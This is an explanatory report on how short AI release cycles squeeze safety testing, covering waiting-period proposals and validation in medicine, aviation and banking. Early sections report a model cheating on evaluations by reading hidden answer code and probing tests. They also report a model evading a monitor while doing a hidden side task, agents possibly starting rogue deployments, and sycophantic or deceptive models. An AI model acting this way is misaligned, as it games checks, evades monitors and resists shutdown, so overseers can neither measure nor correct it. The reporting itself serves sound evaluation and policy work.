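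METR struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, for a different reason. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its practice submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

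The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR concluded that none of these figures was a robust measurement. The immediate problems were that the model cheated and the tasks were too easy. METR did not blame a short deadline, though extra weeks might have allowed it to close loopholes and write harder tasks.

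METR could still assess the risk. OpenAI shared other benchmark scores, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models, and METR concluded that it couldn't fully automate AI research. METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported similar behaviour inside the company. A model that behaved much better in tests might worry METR more, since it could have learned to hide its misconduct. METR wrote that the absence of such hiding is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because checking for it requires deep access to a lab's internal systems.

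Both kinds of problem affected the test of Mythos 5 that June. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks. It said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers, while METR ran only a few tests of its own. In an assessment it called preliminary, METR found that the model did much better than Opus 5 at speeding up a small training run but worse than experts at open-ended research.

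### Automated tests

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times was partly right. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. People could not have read all that text in three weeks. The review helped METR decide that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating.

But as in coding, automation speeds up only part of the work. If four of an evaluation's ten working days are spent running tests and reading transcripts, and automation cuts those four to one, the evaluation still takes seven.

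Automatic scores can also be wrong in the same direction every time. When METR had an AI agent attempt a few real software tasks, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a person's review. Automated monitors miss things too. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts when it answered without reasoning first, and in 14% when it reasoned.

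Automated tests also become outdated as models improve. Recent Claude models have exceeded the highest human baselines on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. Evaluators then need new tests, and for now people have to do much of the work of creating them.

### Reusing earlier results

A lab that releases a slightly improved model every two months may not need a full evaluation each time. In August 2025, METR concluded that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks, including automated AI research. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max arrived three months later, METR mainly had to check that it was such an improvement. METR found no important changes in the model's design, in what its training rewarded, or in what it could do or access. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes and called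 the model a low-risk step.

Anthropic has used similar reasoning in its own assessments. It applied the conclusion about AI research from its Mythos Preview assessment to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because both were less capable than Mythos Preview. It could not do so for Mythos 5, which was more capable than any model before it.

This is the best argument for shorter tests of point releases, but it works only if the evaluator can tell how capable the new model is. METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 75 to 350 minutes, and by this measure a model at the top would be almost five times as capable as one at the bottom. Small gains also add up, as they did between Opus 4 and Opus 5, so an evaluator that relies on an old result has to keep comparing new models with the one it actually tested.

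Test results on behaviour carry over from one model to another less well than results on ability. Mythos 5.1 was about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5 and Opus 5, but in Anthropic's tests it misbehaved slightly more than Opus 5 and less than Mythos 5. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, but would have counted as a minor change on almost any measure of capability.

### Testing during training

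Evaluators can start before a model is finished. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4, and SecureBio tested two early checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development. An early start gives evaluators time to connect their tools, find out which tests are too easy and build better ones. They can then repeat the most important tests on the final version.

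Because the model keeps changing, an evaluator who starts four weeks before launch may test something quite different from what customers get. Charnock and colleagues count this risk as a disadvantage of longer testing periods. OpenAI gave an assurance that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may have been true of o3, but outsiders can confirm it only if they also get the final model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI did give METR the final checkpoint, along with a version without the usual safeguards.

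Because labs now develop several models at once, early testing could in principle be almost continuous. That would suit evaluators with permanent staff better than outside experts who have other jobs. It would also take more of the labs' time, since someone has to arrange secure access and answer questions for each checkpoint.

### Assessing the whole company

METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) announced that METR would assess each company periodically instead of focusing on individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI.

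METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't yet make it hard to shut down. It expected this to change considerably within months.

An assessment like this isn't tied to a launch, so a lab has less reason to rush it. It also covers models that a lab uses internally before releasing them, or never releases. It gives evaluators some of the internal access that METR considered necessary after testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

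This kind of assessment is slow, however. METR published the findings of its pilot on May 19, 64 days after the assessment period ended. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. The delay matters less than it would for a test of public models, because METR had seen internal models that may have been ahead of them. By the time METR's second exercise began in August, Anthropic had launched four flagships since the end of the pilot. Reviews of a company's own assessment can also be slow. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report on May 8, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research.

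The pilot also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have left without the public finding out, and they could remove private information about themselves. METR admitted that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Companies often have the right to approve reports on single models, but they had no such right over the pilot's final report.

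Company-wide assessment would not have answered every question that testers ask before a launch. The pilot dealt with AI agents that act against their developers' wishes. It didn't examine whether a particular model would help a customer make a biological weapon, or whether that model's filters worked, and those risks can change on the day of a release. METR has since used what it learned in the pilot in its short tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so it didn't have to cover everything from the beginning in its ten business days with Mythos 5.1.

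## Laws and proposals that set a minimum testing time

Labs and evaluators usually negotiate testing times, so an evaluator that needs another two weeks can only ask the lab for more time. A legal minimum would change that, but the rules in effect in 2026 are either voluntary or don't specify a number of days. The stricter proposals from that year mostly restrict how a lab uses a new model internally rather than when it can release the model.

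### Rules in effect

The most specific figure is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Signatories must assess a model's risks before putting it on the EU market, so this time comes before the European release. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the code's minimum.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds everyone who sells such models in the EU. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the Act by signing the code. A developer that refuses to sign has to show compliance by other means, and the Act itself doesn't specify a number of days for testing.

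California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that describe how they manage severe risks. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum testing time, but a lab that promised one in its framework might have to keep to it. The possible fine also gives labs a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They found a median score of 18% and many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

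Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. It is also voluntary, so if an evaluator turns down work that doesn't meet these conditions, the lab can choose another evaluator or none.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order sets no minimum, so two days' access would also fit the description. It disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's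 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

A lab can't easily plan around such a system. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, but Anthropic could not have known from the framework whether it would last 5 days or 90. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### Waits before internal use

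In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for legislation by Congress, including a speed limit on AI improving itself. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The lab could still sell the model during the wait, although Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases that are too dangerous.

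Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, starts when training ends, and covers only research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. A lab could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after filing the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the lab couldn't test one version and use another. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear in more capable models.

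The lab could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking that as well but decided against it, partly because labs would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate while training was paused, and the lab could use them all at once afterwards.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes the longest wait. Labs could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors with access to the lab would examine what its models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Customers could use a model long before the lab's own researchers did, so the public would have time to learn what it could do before it helped build stronger models.

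*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, introduced on December 8, that would forbid the largest developers to use a new model for frontier research for some period after its weights last changed. The bill leaves the length of that period blank.

| Rule | Length | Clock starts | What the lab can't do meanwhile | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Start of the evaluation | Put the model on the EU market | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
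| US framework | Up to 30 days | Government access | Nothing specified | Voluntary |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days | End of training | Use the model to improve later ones | Proposal |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | End of training | Use the model to improve later ones | Voluntary |
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Filing with an auditor | Use the model internally, except for safety tests | Proposal |
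| AI Futures Project | About nine months | End of training | Use the model for AI research | Proposal |
| California's SB 27 | Not yet set | Last change to the weights | Use the model for frontier AI research | Bill |

### Fixed waits and short cycles

Twenty business days are about 28 calendar days, or 47% of a 60-day release cycle. A lab that develops several models at once could still release one every 60 days, though each would reach customers later.

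A longer minimum testing time would give evaluators more models to test at once. If nine labs each released a flagship every 44 days, the average in Nikkei's survey, and each model needed 28 days of testing, evaluators would have between five and six flagships to test at any moment (9 × 28/44). With a 90-day minimum, they would have about 18. A few organisations do most of this testing, so a longer minimum could spread the same people over more models without giving each model more attention.

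Lawmakers also have to decide which models need a test. If every update needs one, a lab has to wait a month to release a fix for a minor fault, but if only large improvements do, a lab can improve its models greatly through smaller steps without triggering the rule. For example, if a test were required only when a model beat its predecessor by six points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, none of the six upgrades from Opus 4 to Opus 5 would have needed one, even though their combined gain was large.

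annawang's rule avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. With the same six-point limit, Opus 4.5 would have qualified, because it was seven points above Opus 4. Opus 4.8 would have been next, at 7.7 points above Opus 4.5.

Another kind of gap in SB 27 is its exemption for models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising this exemption. They think algorithms are improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to outperform the older, larger models that a lab could use under a lag of several months. The lab could then do its research with the smaller model without waiting.

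Another proposal, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, would regulate the release cycle directly. Labs would agree on a minimum gap between their own frontier releases, starting at perhaps two weeks and growing by two weeks each time, up to a limit such as 12 or 24 weeks. A 12-week gap would lengthen a 60-day cycle by 24 days. But minor updates would be exempt, so labs could put more of their improvements into those.

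Rules tied to public release don't cover risks that arise before it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends earlier testing because a lab's development and internal use of a powerful model can already endanger the public. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a release unless the lab also delays development and internal use, because otherwise the lab's researchers continue to use the stronger model while everyone else has the old one. Delaying release still makes sense for risks from customers, such as someone using the model to help with a cyberattack.

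### A threshold based on the rate of improvement

A rule could also apply when AI progress speeds up, regardless of the size of each release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for automated AI research. Labs currently set their own thresholds and often check them with private tests, so outsiders struggle to compare them or tell when a lab has crossed one. The proposed method is to put AI progress on a numerical scale, find the normal trend, and check whether a new model departs from it.

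On the ECI, the yearly rate of improvement between two models would be:

rate = 365 × (new score − old score) / days between releases

The normal trend is about 14 points a year. Suppose the threshold is twice that, or 28 points a year, which resembles the doubling in Anthropic's safety policy. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 points more than GPT-5.1 after 28 days. That rate of 48 points a year is well above the threshold, so an auditor would have declared an emergency. In March 2026, two releases later, GPT-5.4 gained 0.3 points in 28 days, a rate of 4 points a year, and the auditor would have declared near-stagnation.

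The shorter the gap between releases, the more the formula magnifies any error in the scores. If the measured difference between two models is off by one point, the yearly rate is off by 4 points when the releases are three months apart, 6 when they are 60 days apart, and 13 when they are 28 days apart. With gaps much under three months, the error can be about as large as the change the auditor is looking for.

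Comparing the new model with one at least three months older, even if others have come out since, fixes this problem. GPT-5.2 was 3.3 points above GPT-5, released 126 days earlier, which is a rate of about 10 points a year. GPT-5.4 was 6.9 points above GPT-5.1 after 112 days, a rate of 22. Neither rate crosses the threshold, and the two are much closer together.

A longer comparison also takes longer to reveal a real change. If progress suddenly doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, a 90-day comparison made a month later would show a rate of about 19. The measured rate would reach 28 after three months, and a lab with a 44-day cycle would have released two more models by then. Auditors could shorten this delay by testing internal models as they finish training, since the formula doesn't depend on a public launch. They would still need scores from a single edition of the index, because Epoch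 AI revises old scores.

### How much a wait would slow progress

Suppose a lab finishes a model every 60 days, and its researchers can't use each one for the first 60. The wait wouldn't double the release cycle, because the researchers would keep working with the previous model. They would be one release behind, which is about 2.3 ECI points at the recent trend. Anthropic's 14-day wait puts its researchers about half a point behind, and a nine-month lag would put them more than ten points behind.

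Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delays are about two and four weeks, respectively.

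Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because slower research at one stage also makes the next stage start later. The two results agree well, but they are not independent evidence because they come from the same model. If the model overestimates how much AI will speed up research, it also overestimates how much a wait would slow it.

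The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days of delay, even if research stopped completely during each one. Lifland is less critical and sees some value in the experiment as practice. He estimates that the experiment would do more than delaying one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continued, which would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

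### Regulatory capture, China and safety fixes

Amodei's plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Established companies often benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

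This objection is weak against the waiting period, which most affects whichever lab has the strongest new model. A small company that never reaches the frontier would never have to wait, and SB 27 would impose its wait only on developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The objection is stronger against the other parts of the plan. Mandatory audits and embedded evaluators cost a small lab more in proportion to its size, and an agency that judges each model separately could favour some companies over others. AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger in its proposal for case-by-case risk assessments, and notes that a government would find it harder to misuse a numerical limit that applies to everyone. The June withdrawal gives American labs some reason to prefer a fixed number of days.

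Foreign competition is a more serious objection, and Amodei partly shares it. He opposes a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed the later milestones by up to five months, it could erase a four-month lead.

The group replies that China would slow down too. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models and use American algorithms, so the group estimates they would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped entirely. The US could also drop the wait if China came too close. And since American labs can't yet protect their models from a determined state, a faster race might give China better models to steal. These are judgments by people who favour a slowdown, and who disagree with Amodei about how much a domestic rule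 can achieve. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would require an international agreement.

A mandatory wait could also delay a safety fix. If a lab discovers that its current model deceives users and trains a better one, a rule that blocks the new model keeps the deceptive one in use. Often the lab can instead return to an earlier version, which needs no new test. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in 2025. Where that isn't enough, annawang would let the auditor approve one named checkpoint for early use against a specific incident, such as a model that is already causing damage. A standards body would later confirm or revoke the approval.

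Amodei's wait has less of this problem because it restricts only research on capabilities. But the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, so someone has to decide whether it counts as capabilities research. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would give them up if they proved too easy for labs to exploit.

### Giving defenders a model first

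A lab can make some users wait longer than others for a new model. For example, it can give a model that is good at finding software flaws to the people who repair software before releasing it to the public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) uses game theory to calculate how long this head start should last.

Their model has three players: a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab chooses a number of weeks, W, during which only the defender has the new AI model, and the attacker uses the previous one until then. The lab can also release the new model to both at once, or to neither. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which about 11% of users install it each week. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. Each attempt at a step takes a week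 and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model, so a step with probability p takes 1/p weeks on average.

Under the paper's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 0.31 probability of finding a flaw each week and, after finding it, a 0.26 probability of writing an exploit each week. The attacker therefore needs about 7 weeks on average (1/0.31 + 1/0.26), while the defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. The following table shows the averages for a single flaw, excluding attacks that start from the patch.

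| Who has which model | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model increases the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to about 3, because the attacker has fewer steps and Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. The defender finishes first if only the defender has the better model.

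The lab then weighs this benefit against the cost of waiting:

lab's payoff = defender's welfare − cost per week × weeks of delay

Landolt and colleagues measure welfare and the cost of delay in units of the damage that one exploit does in a week when no user has the patch. They set the cost of delay at 0.05 units per week. With two flaws to repair, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. This saves 3.48 units of welfare compared with an immediate public release and costs the lab 1.2 units. The frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.27.

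The best head start depends heavily on the assumptions. With one flaw instead of two, it is 12 weeks. A greater loss from delay shortens it, and nobody has good public data on that loss. If delay loses more than about 0.145 units a week, a 24-week head start would be worse than an immediate release, though a shorter one might still be better. GPT-5.1 estimated the probabilities from benchmark results while playing five security experts. The defender's speed at writing and testing patches affected the outcome most, and the attacker's skill at working backwards from a patch affected it least.

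The case for some head start is stronger than the case for exactly 168 days. For each of four upgrades between models, the team ran 150 trials, varying the probabilities at random within the experts' range of disagreement. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the trials. Anthropic has also tried a head start in practice by giving selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

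The calculation assumes that the attacker can't get an equally good model elsewhere during the head start. It covers one release by one lab, and the paper leaves repeated releases and competition for later work. The 24-week head start is almost as long as three of the 60-day release cycles seen in 2026, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. An attacker might therefore download a comparable model before the 24 weeks were over. After that, the delay would still hurt the lab but would no longer give the defender an advantage.

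## Industries that take longer to approve a model than the model lasts

A hospital, bank or aircraft maker usually has to check a model before relying on it, a process known as validation. When validation takes longer than the gap between releases, the model is already out of date on the day the institution approves it:

releases behind = validation time / per-lab gap

If validation takes 12 months and a new model comes out every 60 days, the approved model is about six releases behind by the time it is approved (365/60). If the institution then uses that model for another year while it validates the next one, the model will be about twelve releases behind by the end of that year.

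The approved model's age is a better measure of what the institution is missing than the number of releases it is behind. If the lab split each release into two smaller ones, the approved model would start out twelve releases behind instead of six, but it would be no older. At the recent trend of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a year-old flagship is about 14 points behind the best new model. If five points still equal one doubling of the time horizon, the new model can handle tasks about seven times as long.

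An old model can do some jobs just as well as a new one. Böhlen and Krishna (2026), in *Scrapyard AI*, used Meta's Llama 4, by then an old model, to describe mining sites in satellite images. Llama 4 accepts only ordinary colour images, so they first used simple arithmetic to extract information from the satellite's other wavelengths. They report that this method distinguished mines from cities as well as much more powerful models did. They are right that many retired models are "not broken", though this is one narrow task and they don't expect old models to work in every case.

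An old version becomes a problem if the work is hard enough that a better model would do it noticeably better, if attackers have learned to manipulate the old one, or if the provider switches it off, even when it still works well.

### How long a provider keeps a model running

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. Anthropic gave customers about six months to leave Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, but since December 2025 it has given about two months each time. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its general models and three for specialised versions such as Codex, but it may give as little as two weeks for previews. It may also retire any model faster if safety or legal compliance requires it.

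Customers don't always get the promised notice. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14. Neither looks like a specialised version. A user on OpenAI's community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

The table below shows how long recent models last and how much of that time would remain after a 12-month validation starting on release day.

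| Model | Release | Retirement | Days in service | Days left after validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | 604 | 239 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | Jun 15, 2026 | 389 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | Aug 5, 2026 | 365 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | 491 | 126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Nov 30, 2026 | 427 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 13, 2025 | Apr 1, 2027 | 504 | 139 |
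| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | Jan 22, 2027 | 424 | 59 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | Apr 1, 2027 | 420 | 55 |

A hospital that spent a year validating Opus 4 would have had 24 days to use it, and a year spent on Opus 4.1 would have left no time at all. If the hospital validated models with Opus 4's lifespan one at a time, it would have an approved model for less than a month of each year. More staff would only partly solve the problem. If the hospital began validating every new model on launch day, with six validations under way at once, a new model would be approved every 60 days but could be used for only 24.

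A six-month validation of Opus 4 would have left 207 days before the shutdown, enough time to validate a successor. An institution that validates one model at a time can avoid interruptions only if validation takes less than half the model's service life.

Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, both from early 2024, lasted about 22 and 25 months, roughly twice as long as Anthropic's models last now. The shorter release cycle is a likely cause. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and a lab that keeps every model for a year has to serve more at once if it releases them more often. In early December 2026 Anthropic listed 16 active models. It has committed to preserving the weights of old models and hopes to make them available again one day, but hospitals can't use them in the meantime.

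### What a forced switch involves

When a provider retires a model, software that calls it by name stops working. Make, a service that automates tasks between business applications, warned its customers of this before Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. According to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, any workflow that still used either model after that date would fail. Customers had to find the affected steps and choose a replacement model for each.

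Switching models can take more than changing the model's name. Anthropic recommends that users of Opus 4.5 move to Opus 5.5, which is five releases newer. Opus 4.5 let customers adjust its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Institutions that need repeatable answers often set the temperature to zero. Models from Claude 4.7 onward accept only the default temperature, so a bank that had validated Opus 4.5 at zero could not keep that setting.

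An update can also break a customer's software without making the model less capable. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran exactly as the model wrote them fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. A person would have ignored them, but software that ran the answers unedited would have failed.

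OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both versions and compare the results. The smaller the decline a customer needs to rule out, the more requests it has to test. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right 90% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, a hospital would need about 450 cases with known answers for each version to rule out a drop of more than five percentage points, and about 2,800 to rule out a drop of more than two. Testing both versions on the same patients reduces these numbers, but someone still has to establish the correct diagnosis for each patient.

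### Medical devices

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats patients may count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise. Most devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding review.

An analysis of FDA data by the investment bank BTIG found that the average 510(k) clearance took about 156 days in the first half of 2026, or 2.6 times a 60-day gap between model releases (MedTech Dive, 2026). Premarket approval took an average of about 599 days, or ten such gaps, up from about 402 days the year before. A few very slow cases among only 23 approvals raised that average, so it is not a good forecast for the next device.

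The FDA accounts for only about half of the time a 510(k) review takes. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) separates the days the agency spent working on each review from the days it spent waiting for the manufacturer. For applications from fiscal year 2025, the office for heart devices took 154 days on average, 77 working and 77 waiting. Two other offices, which handle devices such as breathing equipment and kidney machines, averaged 160 and 155 days, split almost as evenly. The radiology office, which reviews most AI devices, may be faster or slower. Still, it seems a typical review would take longer than one release gap even if the FDA answered every letter the day it arrived.

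The FDA's draft goals are modest. MedTech Dive reports that the target for a 510(k) would fall from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032, while the target for premarket approval would stay at 285 days. These figures exclude the time a manufacturer spends on studies before it applies.

According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after it goes on sale, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026. Manufacturers generally lock the models in these devices, so they stop learning before they reach patients. Improving a model after authorisation could therefore require another application and another wait.

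A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer avoid some of these applications. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits the plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how each could affect safety and effectiveness. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the plan can accompany any of the main types of application, and that some changes still need a new application.

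*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a serious lung-scarring disease, updated its model. The manufacturer retrained the model and tested it on patients whose data had not been used in training. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The manufacturer also compared the two versions within subgroups of patients, to make sure that a better overall result did not hide a decline in any subgroup.

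This works because Fibresolve's maker controls the training and the task is narrow. A company that builds a device on Claude or GPT can promise to repeat its own tests, but it can't describe in advance what the AI lab will change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan does not give blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Switching from one flagship model to the next would probably require a new application unless the original plan specifically covered the change.

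The EU AI Act has a similar exception. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition has to be. A provider that describes future changes loosely risks learning later that they needed a new assessment.

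### Aircraft

Aviation has the longest official approval times. The US Federal Aviation Administration says that certifying a changed version of an existing aircraft typically takes three to five years, and a new type five to nine. A lab releasing a flagship model every 60 days would release 18 to 30 of them while a changed version was being certified, and 30 to 55 while a new type was. These times are for the whole aircraft, and an airline can get new software alone approved much faster.

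The greater obstacle is the kind of evidence regulators expect. American and European authorities accept the industry standard DO-178C, which sorts software by the harm a failure could cause. The standard lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Developers have to trace every part of the code to a written requirement, then run tests that show each condition in the code affects the outcome as intended.

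That method doesn't suit a neural network. No particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise the runway in rain". Tests that exercise every line of code are also nearly useless, because a network performs much the same arithmetic for every input, so a single picture may run all of the code without showing how the network will handle the next one.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) sets out an alternative called "learning assurance". The developer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, such as altitudes, weather and lighting, and shows that the training data represent them. After training, the developer tests the model on separate data, then checks that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. The guidance covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with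 one, and leaves more independent systems for later. It excludes models that continue to learn in flight. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

An aircraft maker would have great difficulty showing that a flagship language model meets these conditions. It can't show that the training data match the model's operating conditions if another company chose the data and keeps them secret. The systems that fit the guidance are small networks that the aircraft maker or its supplier trains for one purpose.

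An aviation neural network whose owner holds the weights is hardly affected by the labs' release cycle. No provider can retire it, and it only has to keep doing the job the authorities approved it for. Aviation is therefore probably among the industries that suffer least from short release cycles, even though its approvals take the longest relative to how long models last.

### Banks

American bank regulators have chosen flexibility over fixed schedules. In their 2011 guidance on model risk (the chance of losses from a wrong or misused model), they told banks to validate models before use and review them at least once a year. Three agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026.

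The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as unenforceable, and as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance applies to models such as those that score borrowers, but excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. It therefore doesn't cover the flagship models whose release cycle has shortened. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell warns that banks still have to manage the risks of these tools under the general rules.

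The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and the OCC calls it a "living document" that it expects to update regularly.

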